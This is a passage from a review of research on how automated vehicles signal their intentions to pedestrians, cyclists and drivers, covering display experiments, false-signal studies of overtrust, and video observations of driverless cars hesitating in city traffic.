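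Ye and colleagues describe a virtual-reality experiment in Delft by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues, in which 55 people met vehicles with different appearances and displays. Those who recognised a vehicle as automated reported more trust but were generally less willing to cross in front of it. This is a good reason not to treat a high trust rating as evidence that a display will get people to cross.

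### Words, symbols, eyes, projections and sounds

In experiments, people usually understand a vehicle's message best when it is in words. In a 2018 comparison that Rouchitsas and Alm describe, people watched animations of five designs: headlights that turned like eyes, a smile, the words "You Can Cross", a flashing green light and a crosswalk projected onto the road. They judged the car's intention most accurately from the words, followed by the projected crosswalk.

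In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022) obtained similar results from 85 people in China who watched animations of a braking car and rated its displays from 1 to 5. Words alone averaged 4.09 and words with a symbol 3.86. A symbol alone averaged 3.05, a picture of traffic lights 2.99, arrows 2.65 and a tick or cross 2.51.

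Text displays have drawbacks that such ratings don't measure. Pedestrians must be close enough to make out the letters, and three of de Clercq and colleagues' participants found the text hard to read at a distance. Reading also takes time, during which a pedestrian isn't watching the next lane. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, cite a simulation in which text held people's attention for longer than flashing lights did.

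Lights are visible from farther away, but people have to learn what they mean. In another experiment, Ackermann and colleagues compared displays and found that light strips were the hardest to understand without explanation. In an online survey by Zhang and colleagues, people confused a light pattern for "planning to go" with the one for "waiting", a mistake that could put someone in front of a car as it pulls away.

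To find out which features of a moving light matter, Xiao and colleagues showed 40 students videos of an approaching car whose headlights swept or blinked, quickly or slowly, over a larger or smaller area. The speed of the animation had the most influence, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its highlights, faster lights deterred people from crossing, but according to its abstract, they led to more crossing. The other main result, which is more useful to designers, is that the lights mattered mainly when the car kept a constant speed or was still some way off. Once it was braking, people relied on the braking instead.

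Pictures need less learning than abstract lights if they move or look familiar. Othersen and colleagues found that an animated walking figure was easier to understand than a static drawing of an eye, and participants in an experiment by Stadler and colleagues preferred arrows and a raised hand to light strips. Eye-like headlights that turn toward pedestrians can help them decide slightly faster. In one virtual-reality test cited by Guo and colleagues, people took 2.03 seconds to decide with the eyes and 2.32 seconds without them. The eyes turned only when the car was going to yield, so people may have decided faster because they saw a change, whether or not it resembled a gaze.

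A projection can display a message at the place where the danger is. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), 54 people in their twenties crossed a two-lane road in virtual reality. Two automated trucks stopped for them in the near lane and hid a car that was approaching in the far lane and did not yield. Simulated rain increased a truck's braking distance at 50 km/h from 18 to 22 metres.

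The researchers tested three warnings: the words "Caution blind spot" on the side of the truck, the same words projected on the road ahead of the hidden car, and a three-second alarm. The projection worked best overall, improving people's safety margins and their awareness of the risk. The alarm could alert them but not show them where to look. It also played through each participant's headphones, whereas an alarm on a street would startle everyone within earshot.

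Pedestrians' responses to sound signals depend on the type of sound. In a virtual-reality experiment by Deb and colleagues (2018), people crossed fastest when the car played music or a voice said "safe to cross". They crossed more slowly with a horn than with no signal, as might be expected, since drivers mostly use horns to warn people off. *Effect of Signal Design of Autonomous Vehicle Intention Presentation on Pedestrians’ Cognition* reports that participants preferred the voice because they feared that other noise would interfere with music or a horn. Merat and colleagues surveyed pedestrians and cyclists who had encountered a real automated shuttle-like vehicle at live demonstrations, and found that they preferred lights and non-verbal sounds to text and speech.

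### Information or instruction, turquoise or green

"WALK" did well in these experiments partly because it is an instruction. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, people recognised advice to the pedestrian more easily than information about the vehicle, found it less ambiguous and felt more comfortable with it. When a display describes the vehicle's state, the pedestrian has to work out what that means for them. A sad face on a car that is not yielding, for example, might describe the car or the person looking at it.

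Song and colleagues, however, showed people videos of a car that displayed either "OK!" or "GO!" and found no effect of the wording on how often or how quickly they would cross. Both messages did better than no message. The evidence for instructions also comes almost entirely from scenes with one pedestrian, so it doesn't cover the problem of several people reading the same display.

*Pedestrians’ Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle’s Intent to Stop* reports an experiment with still images in which 25% of crossing decisions went against the car's display. Many people refused to cross on green when the car was close, and some crossed on red when it was far away. Those who did accept a green signal from a close car took longer to decide. These results ease the worry that pedestrians will obey displays blindly, although participants had only a still image from which to judge whether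 the car was slowing.

Studies also disagree about what vehicles should report. The people Merat and colleagues surveyed cared most about whether the vehicle had detected them. When Mahadevan and colleagues tested prototypes in a parking garage, participants considered the vehicle's intention more important. Intention seems more useful to someone deciding whether to cross, because a car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on.

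Green is similarly ambiguous. Of Guo and colleagues' 85 participants, 48 said they wanted it as a feature, and the researchers recommend it for a yielding car. But in Zhang and colleagues' survey, people preferred green lights for a car that was setting off and red for one that was slowing down. A pedestrian could therefore read a green light either as a signal to cross or as a sign that the car is about to move. De Clercq and colleagues used green for a car that was keeping its speed, while Petzoldt and colleagues used it for one that was braking.

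Turquoise does not conflict with traffic signals because none of them use it. Werner (2019) recommended it for automated vehicles for that reason and because it stands out and people find it attractive. However, nobody can guess its meaning. It therefore suits a marker lamp, which requires no response from pedestrians, better than an urgent message to someone who has never seen a turquoise lamp.

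### Children, older people and people who cannot see

Most participants in these experiments are students, but the people who might need help most are often much younger or older. Charisi and colleagues showed children aged 7 to 10 pictures of signals and asked who had the right of way. The children did best with traffic lights, traffic signs, and drawings of children holding placards that read "GO" or "STOP". The design they recognised least was a car with human features, although designers often defend faces as universal. They also recognised red, green and orange more accurately than purple or shades of blue, which is a reason not to use turquoise for anything beyond marking the vehicle. The study used a picture questionnaire, so it could not test whether a child would look at the signal before running after a ball.

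In Guo and colleagues' study, participants over 60 rated words more highly than those under 46 did. They also rated symbols, alone or with words, more highly than some younger groups did. People without a driving licence favoured words too. The researchers recorded preferences but did not test how well older participants could read the display from a distance.

For older pedestrians, having enough time to cross may be the harder problem. Ye and colleagues' platoon paper describes an experiment in which Liu and Tung showed 32 people videos of approaching vehicles. Older participants decided to cross at the same points as younger ones, without allowing for their slower walking. Studies of real crossings have more often found that older people wait for longer gaps, so this result may be partly due to participants sitting at a keyboard rather than standing at a road. Still, someone who walks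 at 0.9 metres per second takes 3.9 seconds to cross the lane in the braking example, one second longer than a car that didn't stop would take to arrive. A display that changes early will help people who walk this slowly only if the car waits until they are across.

Blind pedestrians cannot use lights, written words, displayed eyes or projections. They can perceive sound and touch, but the experiments on those were mostly about the preferences of people who can see. All participants in the studies by Guo and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues had normal or corrected vision, and Rouchitsas and Alm note that researchers in several field studies screened people for eyesight and mobility. The falling motor note in *Sound Decisions* is promising because a listener can hear continuously that a car is slowing. A voice that announces "safe to cross" is riskier for someone who cannot see which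 car it comes from or whom it is for.

Vibration would avoid that confusion by reaching only the person with the phone. Mahadevan and colleagues combined a vibrating phone with an animated face on the car, and participants rated the combination the least effective of four designs. The participants could see the car, so their ratings are a poor guide to what a blind person would want.

### Why virtual reality favours displays

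Rouchitsas and Alm found that the benefit of displays depended on the kind of experiment. All seven virtual-reality studies in their review reported some benefit, such as quicker decisions or a greater sense of safety. Most of the eight that used screens or pictures were also favourable. The five with physical prototypes had mixed results.

In one of those five studies, by Habibovic, people felt less safe with an apparently automated car than with a human-driven one, but equally safe when the automated car had a light strip. Hensch and colleagues put a light bar on the roof of a car in a parking area. Most passers-by felt safer with the human-driven car whether the bar was on or not, and they found the bar's signals hard to understand. Clamann and colleagues displayed either the car's speed or a crossing symbol on its grille. Neither display changed how long people took to decide whether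 to cross, and most said they had relied on the car's distance and speed.

Rouchitsas and Alm suggest that people were warier around real cars and unfamiliar technology, which is plausible. They also suggest that the physical studies relied mainly on ratings, which are less dependable than reaction times. That does not explain the clearest negative result, because Clamann and colleagues measured decision times.

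The headset probably accounts for some of the difference. Four of de Clercq and colleagues' participants complained about its low resolution. In a coarse image, it is hard to see a distant car's nose dip or the car begin to slow, so a bright display replaces information that pedestrians would have on a street. The virtual display is also free of sunlight and has little around it to distract participants, unlike the displays that many people overlooked on real streets.

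Rouchitsas and Alm nevertheless conclude that the virtual-reality studies demonstrate a genuine benefit. The studies do show one for people who see the display and have learned what it means. Researchers would have to give people the same task with the same display on both a virtual car and a real one to find out how much of that benefit remains outdoors, and none of the 20 studies in the review did this.

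## Experiments on false signals, busy roads and other road users

In most display experiments, a participant meets one car at a time and its signal is always correct, so relying on it carries no risk. On a street, a display can be wrong, or it can correctly show that the car is stopping but mislead a pedestrian because the car is stopping for somebody else. Cyclists and drivers also see the display, from other angles and at other speeds.

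### A light that comes on when the car does not stop

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, let people get used to a reliable signal and then made it fail. Their 60 participants, aged 18 to 35, walked around in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds while a car came round a blind bend at 48 km/h toward a single-lane crossing point. When the car was going to yield, a thick band of white light around its top edges and grille usually began to pulse. The researchers told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. The light was reliable for the first 36 encounters and came on in 18 of them. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed.

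Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Some had walked more than a metre into the lane, far enough for the car to hit them. Each participant had already met 12 cars that drove past without the light, and only four people had been on the road when any of those passed. Almost everyone had walked to the edge of the road and stopped there until the light came on, so the light very probably made them go. The 19 do not include people who stepped out, noticed that the car was not slowing and got back in time.

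Pedestrians who set off the instant the light appeared still could not have crossed at a normal pace before the car reached them. At 48 km/h a car covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds, while walking across the 4.2-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second takes 3 seconds.

The researchers expected people to rely less on a light that came on late. For 28 participants it normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other 25 one second after. When the car did yield, people with the early light entered the road sooner, but at the first false signal the groups did not differ, with 10 of the 28 and 9 of the 25 on the road. At a second false signal, 13 encounters later, none of the 28 were on the road but 5 of the 25 were, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people with the early light had learned to pause and check that the car was slowing, while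 those with the late light had too little time to learn this. That is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results, and the difference was only five people.

The 36% is probably higher than it would be on a street, for two reasons. The team had made the light brighter because participants in a pilot sometimes overlooked an earlier version. The cars were also virtual, so participants may have been a little less careful than usual. Seven people clearly weren't afraid of the cars. They repeatedly walked out in front of ones that were not yielding, and some were run over. The team excluded these seven, though including them hardly changes the results.

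### Experiments in which few people stepped out

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports a virtual-reality experiment with a false signal. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked their way and they had to use the road to get past it. A car approached at 30 km/h and displayed either a green walking figure, which meant that it would stop, or a yellow hand, which meant that it would drive on. For nine participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth of 12 runs. All nine waited, including those for whom the car displayed the hand and then stopped. In the other 207 runs, everybody did what the display indicated.

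The people who waited in front of a stationary car said they did so because of the displayed hand. A display can therefore outweigh what pedestrians see the car do, at least when the display is a signal to wait and the mistake only delays them.

The dangerous error is a green figure on a car that drives on, and only four or five people encountered it. Even if each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, there would be an 11% to 17% chance that none of them did, so the two results are compatible. Most participants in this experiment also probably waited to see the car slow down. They took an average of 13 seconds from the start of a run to step into the road, whereas a car that kept its speed reached them less than five seconds after it appeared.

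*Crossing in the dark* (2026) describes a larger test in the Leeds simulator. Lee, Madigan and colleagues had 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 decide whether to cross between two approaching cars, by day and by night. The second car sometimes slowed, and a band of cyan light sometimes pulsed when it did. At the end of each block of trials, the band lit up on a car that kept going. This false signal had no significant effect on whether people crossed. The abstract says that it mainly affected younger pedestrians, but the only evidence for that is one collision in the younger group's 58 trials and none in the older group's 34.

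The light may have misled so few people this time for several reasons. Participants had seen it on about eight cars before the first false signal, compared with 18 in the earlier experiment. The false signal also came from a car only three seconds behind another, and people rarely cross in so short a gap. When the second car did not slow, participants crossed in 14% of the three-second gaps and 56% of the five-second ones. Only 5 of the 46 participants mentioned the light when asked what information they had used.

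The amount of practice people have with a signal may matter most. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, people who were familiar with a signal crossed early whether or not the car would yield, and had more collisions than people for whom the signal was new. Pedestrians who live among signalling cars would get far more practice than an hour in a laboratory provides. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people would come to rely on a signal, even if they exaggerate how boldly people walk in front of a car.

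### How quickly trust returns

In both earlier experiments, trust fell sharply at the false signal and came back almost at once. On Kaleefathullah and colleagues' scale from 1 to 10, average trust was between 1.6 and 2.4 when the light was wrong. Trust recovered at the next encounter, but not completely. Over the 12 encounters after the first false signal, people with the early light trusted the car significantly less than before, and both groups stepped onto the road later.

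Holländer and colleagues found the same drop and recovery in the ninth and tenth runs. They also cite a significant difference between the two groups over the whole experiment as evidence that a single error severely affected people's sense of safety. But in the paper's table, the group that saw the error felt safer on average (4.31 out of 5) than the group that did not (3.88), so the run-by-run ratings are better evidence of the error's effect.

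Afterwards, seven of the nine people who had seen the wrong display said that the car had behaved as they expected. Holländer and colleagues take this, together with the quick recovery, as a possible sign of overtrust. It is hard to tell, because a person who has seen many correct signals and one wrong one has good reason to expect the next to be correct. But in the earlier example of the crossing game, stepping out made sense only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 signals were false, and someone who has seen 19 signals, one of them false, cannot reasonably assume that. It makes sense for them to look for braking when they see the light, but not to cross on the light alone.

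Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, tested the effect of frequent errors. Nineteen people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 watched videos of a real car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h and imagined that they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. The researchers had edited a light bar into the windscreen. A steady light meant that the car was driving itself, and a light sweeping from side to side meant that the car was going to yield. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the light was 4.75 at the start and 5.32 after 18 videos in which it was always right. After 18 more, in which it was wrong six times, average trust was 4.04, significantly lower than at the start.

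A trust rating at the midpoint of the scale seems high for a signal that was wrong one time in three, which is too unreliable to use when deciding whether to step into a road. However, half of the errors were harmless because the car never entered the participant's path. In those cases, the light indicated that the car would yield, but the car drove straight past the parking space. Trust might have fallen further if every error had threatened a collision.

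Older participants trusted the light more than younger ones (5.17 and 4.29 on average), although the two groups scored almost identically on general propensity to trust automation. The errors also lowered older people's opinion of the light's usefulness less than younger people's. Older people were nevertheless the more cautious group in *Crossing in the dark*. When they waited for a car to slow, they set off 7.2 seconds after the previous car had passed, compared with 6.1 seconds for younger people. The light shortened the wait for both groups and removed the extra delay otherwise seen at night.

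Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, asked whether a display of the car's intent helps people to calibrate their trust and cross safely. According to Hensch and colleagues, Faas's work also showed that trust falls only temporarily after a single malfunction and keeps rising over three weeks of encounters with a working display. Kaleefathullah and colleagues mention another study by Faas, in which the display showed only that the car was driving itself. Some participants worried afterwards that such a lamp could make pedestrians trust the car too much and pay less attention to it, a concern that applies to any lamp marking a car as automated.

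### A correct signal for somebody else

A working display can still mislead people. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that pedestrians would see the same thing if a car signalled that it was stopping for another pedestrian, or for a zebra crossing farther down the road. The light would be correct, because the car is about to yield, but a person standing nearer to the car could not tell that it would yield only after passing them.

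Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is going to stop for someone 20 metres beyond you. If it brakes as in the earlier example, it needs 32 metres to stop, so it starts to brake 12 metres before it reaches you. If its light comes on one second earlier, the car is 26 metres away from you at that point. You then see it slow, which seems to confirm the message, but it passes you at 39 km/h.

In one respect this is worse than the false signal in the simulator. Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that a real car would also try to brake for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. If a person steps out one second after a light comes on at 38 metres, the car is still about 25 metres away, and software that reacts in 0.2 seconds could stop it in about 16. In the example with two pedestrians, the car is only 12 metres away by then and needs about 17 to stop, so automatic braking would make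 the collision less severe but could not prevent it.

The example depends on its numbers, which would change with a slower car or a later light. But people often stand along the same stretch of kerb, so this kind of mistake will probably be much more common than a faulty display.

### More than one lane

On a road with several lanes, pedestrians may see two displays at once, and one may belong to a car outside the lane they are about to enter. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual road with two lanes in each direction while a headset tracked their eyes. The automated cars had no display, an informative message such as "Braking" or "Driving", or an instructive one such as "Walk" or "Stop".

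Both kinds of display affected participants' mental load and made distraction more likely. The informative messages were more demanding. People looked longer at the display on the car they were dealing with, and their gaze spread more widely to cars in the other lane.

The instructive messages caused more outright mistakes. Most misjudgments happened when a car in the other lane was yielding and signalled this, but the car the pedestrian had to deal with was not yielding. "Walk" is then correct for the yielding car's lane but dangerous if applied to both. "Braking" is also easy to misapply, but it describes the car that displays it, so a pedestrian has some reason to check what the other car is doing.

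These results complicate the preference for instructions that participants showed in simpler experiments. Instructions spare pedestrians from having to work out what a message means for them, a step they should not skip on a multi-lane road. The extra looking that came with informative messages may not all be distraction, because somebody about to cross four lanes ought to look at cars in the other lanes. Eye tracking can establish where people looked and for how long, but researchers have to interpret whether a long look means confusion or care.

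Most of the participants were postgraduates, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. They probably understood the displays better than most people would, so the general public could make mistakes more often.

### Streets where only some cars signal

For many years, any cars with displays will share the road with cars that have none. A pedestrian who sees no light on an approaching car cannot be sure whether it has no display or has one that is off because the car is not going to yield. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* describes this as a neglected question and sets out to study how pedestrians respond when a display stays off. An unlit display could discourage them from crossing, just as a lit one encourages them.

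People seem to carry over what they learn from cars with a front brake light to cars without one. In *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles*, the researchers varied the share of cars in a video that had this light. The share affected how willing participants were to cross in front of the cars without it, whether or not those cars yielded. The size and direction of the effect depended on how far away the car was, so mixing the two kinds of car could make people either more or less cautious around the unequipped ones.

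Kaleefathullah and colleagues created a similar mixture by leaving the light off in a quarter of the encounters in which the car yielded. People trusted those cars less and entered the road later, although the cars braked in the same way. The light may have encouraged people, or its absence may have held them back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that saw only cars without lights.

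If a light saves pedestrians a second at each equipped car but delays them by a second at each unequipped one, they save no time overall until more than half of the cars have lights. In experiments that show the same participants a car with and without a display, both the time saved and the delay count as benefits of the display.

### One signal for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Separate displays for each kind of road user would clutter a car with messages, so Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested in *eHMI for All* whether a single design could serve everyone. They put a slowly pulsing cyan light band on all four sides of a virtual car, and 40 people encountered it as pedestrians, as cyclists on a stationary bicycle with a fan to simulate wind, and as drivers using a steering wheel and pedals.

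As pedestrians, participants crossed a two-lane road on which half of the cars in the near lane were automated, and one of these eventually stopped for them. As cyclists, they rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. As drivers, they wanted to turn left at a junction without signs or lights, where two other cars, one of them automated, were also turning left. Under German priority rules, each of the three cars had to wait for another, so none could go until one gave way. In some versions the researchers added bystanders, and in others a cyclist or pedestrian who got in the way.

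With the light, people in all three roles felt safer, trusted the automated cars more, found the system more useful and felt less mental strain. The benefit did not differ between roles or levels of distraction, except in how usable people found the system. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for everyone, which would make it much easier to agree on a standard.

This is encouraging evidence that people can understand the light, and the junction is a good test because it is a real deadlock, where human drivers would probably wave or flash their headlights. But the researchers included only situations in which the automated car yields, because those are the most ambiguous. The light was therefore always right, and greater trust in it was always justified. The experiment cannot show whether a cyclist or driver would be more or less likely than a pedestrian to follow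 a light that was false or intended for someone else. A band visible from every side also creates more opportunities for people to follow a signal intended for someone else.

### What cyclists need

In *Cyclists and Automated Vehicles’ Interactions*, Zhao, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) review 89 papers, 51 on human-driven vehicles and 38 on automated ones. They included the first group because they expect much of what shapes encounters with human drivers to matter with automated vehicles too. They left out electric bicycles and lorries to keep the review manageable, although both are common in cities.

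Overtaking is the largest difference between how pedestrians and cyclists encounter cars. A pedestrian usually meets a car from the side and can stay on the kerb until it has gone. A cyclist is already on the road, and the car often comes from behind, where the rider cannot see a display on its front. The rider depends on the car to leave enough room, and several studies in the review examine when human drivers do so. Drivers pass closer when lanes are narrow and shoulders wide, and when two cyclists ride side by side. They also pass closer when the cyclist rides nearer the middle of the lane and an oncoming vehicle is close. In one field experiment, drivers left significantly more room where the law required five feet than where it required three feet or set no distance.

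Groups of cyclists seem particularly at risk. Over 80% of the unsafe events involving groups happened when the vehicle was travelling in the same direction as the riders, compared with 17% to 19% for lone cyclists.

An automated vehicle could reduce this risk without any display by keeping a fixed distance and waiting behind the cyclist until the opposite lane is clear. Cyclists in Pittsburgh complained about this. A light on the back of the car would not have helped, because the rider sees it only after the car has passed.

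At junctions, cyclists need earlier notice than pedestrians of what a car is going to do. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h who takes one second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop, so they must decide almost two seconds before they would reach the car's path. A pedestrian can stop within a step or two. Waiting also takes more effort for a cyclist, who has to get back up to speed. A signal for cyclists therefore has to be legible from farther away, and from the side as well as the front if the car is about to turn across a cycle path.

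Trust can determine whether a person insists on going first. In an experiment by Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020), participants gave way to automated cars more often if they had first watched a negative video about them than if they had watched a positive one. The less they trusted what automated vehicles could do, the more inclined they were to slow down. Because the researchers chose which video people saw, the experiment gives better evidence than a survey would that what people hear about automated cars changes how they behave around them. A cyclist who has seen only good news and keeps going is relying on the car to have detected them, whereas slowing for a car that would have yielded loses them only momentum.

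### Signals for the driver behind

Drivers have metal around them and are used to reading lights on cars, so they need less help than cyclists. But a driver following an automated vehicle sees its brake lights and may not see why it is braking. This is most confusing during a minimal risk manoeuvre, when the software cannot continue safely and brings the vehicle to a stop, because the vehicle may slow down on an open road with nothing in front of it.

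Hub, Hess and colleagues, in *Promoting trust in HAVs of following manual drivers*, studied whether light signals, combined with the way the vehicle moves, could help the driver behind to trust it in such a situation. Unlike most displays for pedestrians, these signals do not need to help settle who goes first. The following driver mainly needs to understand early that the vehicle will stop, so that they can brake or go round it.

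### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Researchers often recommend informative messages because they leave the decision to the pedestrian, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the multi-lane experiment, they led to fewer misjudgments than instructions but took more of people's attention. They also do not prevent overreliance. The light that misled 19 of 53 people in Leeds was an informative message. It meant only that the car was yielding, but those 19 people treated it as permission to walk.

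Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested whether it is safer to turn the light on only after the car has begun to brake, when its movement can confirm the message. They found no benefit at the first false signal, and the late light saved less time than an early one.

A signal aimed at one pedestrian would prevent confusion when a car stops for someone else or when several people see the same display. None of the experiments with false signals tested such a signal. Headlights that turn toward a pedestrian and messages sent to a phone could work this way, but they have mostly been tested with one pedestrian present, so nobody else was there to misread them. Two people standing side by side would also find it hard to tell which of them the headlights were facing. A projection on the road has an advantage here because it can mark where the car will stop, which the nearer pedestrian doesn't know.

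Training is the most common recommendation. Holländer and colleagues want people to learn how to interpret displays and to remember that the displays can fail. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for another person or for a crossing farther on. Neither team tested such training. Participants in Leeds did learn that the light meant the car was yielding, which may well have encouraged them to rely on it.

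The closest thing to a test of training is the second false signal. The number of people on the road fell from 19 at the first false signal to 5 at the second. The frightening first experience therefore taught most of them to check, at least for the next quarter of an hour or so, but a leaflet or a school lesson may be much less effective. Training also cannot reach some street users, such as young children and visitors from places without automated cars.

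Holländer and colleagues also ask manufacturers to agree on a common set of signals, so that pedestrians do not have to learn a different set for each brand. This would reduce misunderstandings about what a light means, but it would not show pedestrians whom the light is for. Pedestrians would also become familiar with the signals sooner, and in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?* familiarity was associated with more collisions when the car did not yield.

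## Observations of driverless vehicles in city traffic

In experiments, researchers decide in advance when a car will stop, start or light up, but encounters on city streets are unplanned. Automated vehicles there sometimes halt, creep forward or drive on when a human driver probably would not. Researchers have studied these encounters mainly on video, while journalists, residents and city officials have contributed tests and complaints. Some people find the vehicles too hesitant, while others, sometimes in the same city, complain that they don't stop for people at crosswalks.

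### Stops that other people misread

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, studied hesitation with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen in *The Halting Problem* (2023). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while testing self-driving cars. Choi's *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* identifies the cars as Waymos and Teslas.

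The researchers analysed individual sequences in depth and did not try to count events. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that Brown and others search such recordings for moments when an encounter goes wrong, then use software to annotate those moments in detail. The method helps explain why people were confused, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

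In one video, a family of four in the United States stands at the kerb of a residential street, where there is no crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them instead and stays there for 11 seconds. Just as the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

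The family had good reason to go when they did, because the car had stood still for 11 seconds after being waved on and seemed to be waiting for them to go first. The video doesn't show why the car then moved. Perhaps the software classified them as not intending to cross because they had stood still for so long. Brown says that a car like this stops to avoid pedestrians and "ends up driving into them anyway". That is too strong for this case, since nobody was hurt, though a pedestrian who was slower to jump back might have been.

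An external display might have shown the family sooner that the car was waiting for them. But the trouble began when the car didn't respond to the wave, and a display would not have helped with that. Most research on displays concerns signals from vehicles to people rather than from people to vehicles.

Choi describes another of the videos, in which a self-driving car had the right of way at an intersection but let five other cars go first, even though the other drivers had slowed down to let it through.

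In *The halting problem*, a talk on the same research, Brown (2021) compares a stop in traffic to a pause in conversation. People pause on purpose, for example to get someone's attention, and listeners treat the pause as meaningful. Drivers likewise pause to yield. When an automated vehicle halts because its software is uncertain, other people think it is yielding. If they go just as the vehicle starts again, both have to stop, and they can end up in a standoff.

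Four-way stops, where drivers on every approach must halt and then go roughly in order of arrival, regularly cause this kind of trouble. According to Stockholm University, the self-driving cars Brown filmed at them in the United States took a very long time to decide whether to go, and sometimes set off at the same moment as another car and had to stop again.

A car that creeps forward can be as confusing as one that stops. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, a 2023 study of Tesla users, quotes people who had tried the test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which a person in the driver's seat has to supervise. One said the car would pause at a four-way stop and then creep through "when it's clearly time to go", and that other people stopped, stared and raised both hands. Another driver pressed the accelerator at intersections to avoid missing a turn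 and confusing everyone else.

These hesitations often had trivial causes. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, mentions a driver who was slow to enter a junction and a traffic cone slightly out of place. He and his colleagues suggest that designers treat movement as a vocabulary with five elements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. To let someone cross, for instance, a car could stop well short of them and stay there until they have crossed.

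The Halting Problem footage is several years old, and some of it shows cars that were never meant to drive without supervision, so it is weak evidence about how often a Waymo hesitates in 2026. But Brown's explanation of why a badly timed stop misleads people would apply to any vehicle that stops in uncertain situations, whatever its software version.

### Pedestrians who make room for a shuttle

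Pedestrians often give way to vehicles in narrow streets. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied how people did this for the Smart Shuttle, an automated van on trial in the old centre of Sion, a Swiss town of about 35,000 people. The shuttle followed a fixed route at no more than 20 km/h and stopped for any unexpected obstacle. An operator rode along to take over when necessary. The shuttle had no external display or other outward sign that it was driving itself.

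Two or three cameras inside the shuttle filmed the road and the cabin. Mlynář watched all eight hours recorded in 2016 and 2017 and found 35 cases in which pedestrians stopped walking, turned toward the shuttle and let it pass. To check that they were giving way, he kept only the 18 cases in which the operator acknowledged them or the film showed them stop walking beforehand or resume just afterwards. Conversation analysts similarly judge what a remark meant to people from what those people did next.

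Pedestrians made way for the driverless shuttle mostly where the street was too narrow for both. At one point, the walls were 2.40 metres apart and the shuttle was 2.11 metres wide, which left about 15 centimetres on each side. A woman walking toward this gap saw the shuttle already in it, abruptly changed direction and waited round the corner. Café seating or a parked vehicle could temporarily create the same problem elsewhere.

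Standing aside for the shuttle in Sion does not show distrust of it. According to the paper, people also stand aside for ordinary cars, motorcycles and wheelbarrows. Some pedestrians in Sion may also have wanted a good look at the shuttle. The study has no count of pedestrians who could have stood aside but didn't.

Shuttle operators routinely thanked pedestrians with a wave or a smile, but a robotaxi would have no operator to do this. At Nottingham, pedestrians waved thanks even though the driver's seat appeared empty. Nobody has tested whether people will keep making room for a vehicle if they are never thanked.

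Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, filmed other automated shuttles while riding them over a long period. She told Stockholm University that a shuttle's sudden stop frustrates people who are in a hurry, even if stopping is technically the safest choice. She argues that when people make space for the vehicle, it should promptly speed up and use that space. She says human interaction has no "time-out mode", so people will read meaning into a stop even if none was intended.

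### People who block or tease the cars

Some people have worked out that driverless cars will wait for them. The Autopian's *Waymo report suggests automated vehicles are better at avoiding crashes than humans* describes a driver stuck between two Waymos. The one in front had a green light but did not enter the intersection because people kept walking across. The writer thinks they were confident that the car would do nothing about it.

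Millard-Ball's argument predicts this behaviour, but the observation comes from one corner on one occasion. Such cases are also hard to interpret. In a similar one, a commenter on Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reported that a stream of people walking to a parking garage held up a Waymo and several cars behind it at a stop sign for at least five minutes. The commenter blamed the crowd, but others replied that pedestrians at a crosswalk have priority, so a law-abiding human driver would also have had to wait.

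Other people test the cars for fun. Hawkins, in *For the love of god, don't play chicken with the self-driving cars*, describes an encounter between the investor Josh Elman and a Waymo minivan outside his home in California, and worries that self-driving cars "may also turn people into jackasses". Cyclists in Pittsburgh admitted to similar tests. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports that an operator had to make three emergency stops even in a controlled experiment with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, though some of the pedestrians' boldness came from knowing the operator was there.

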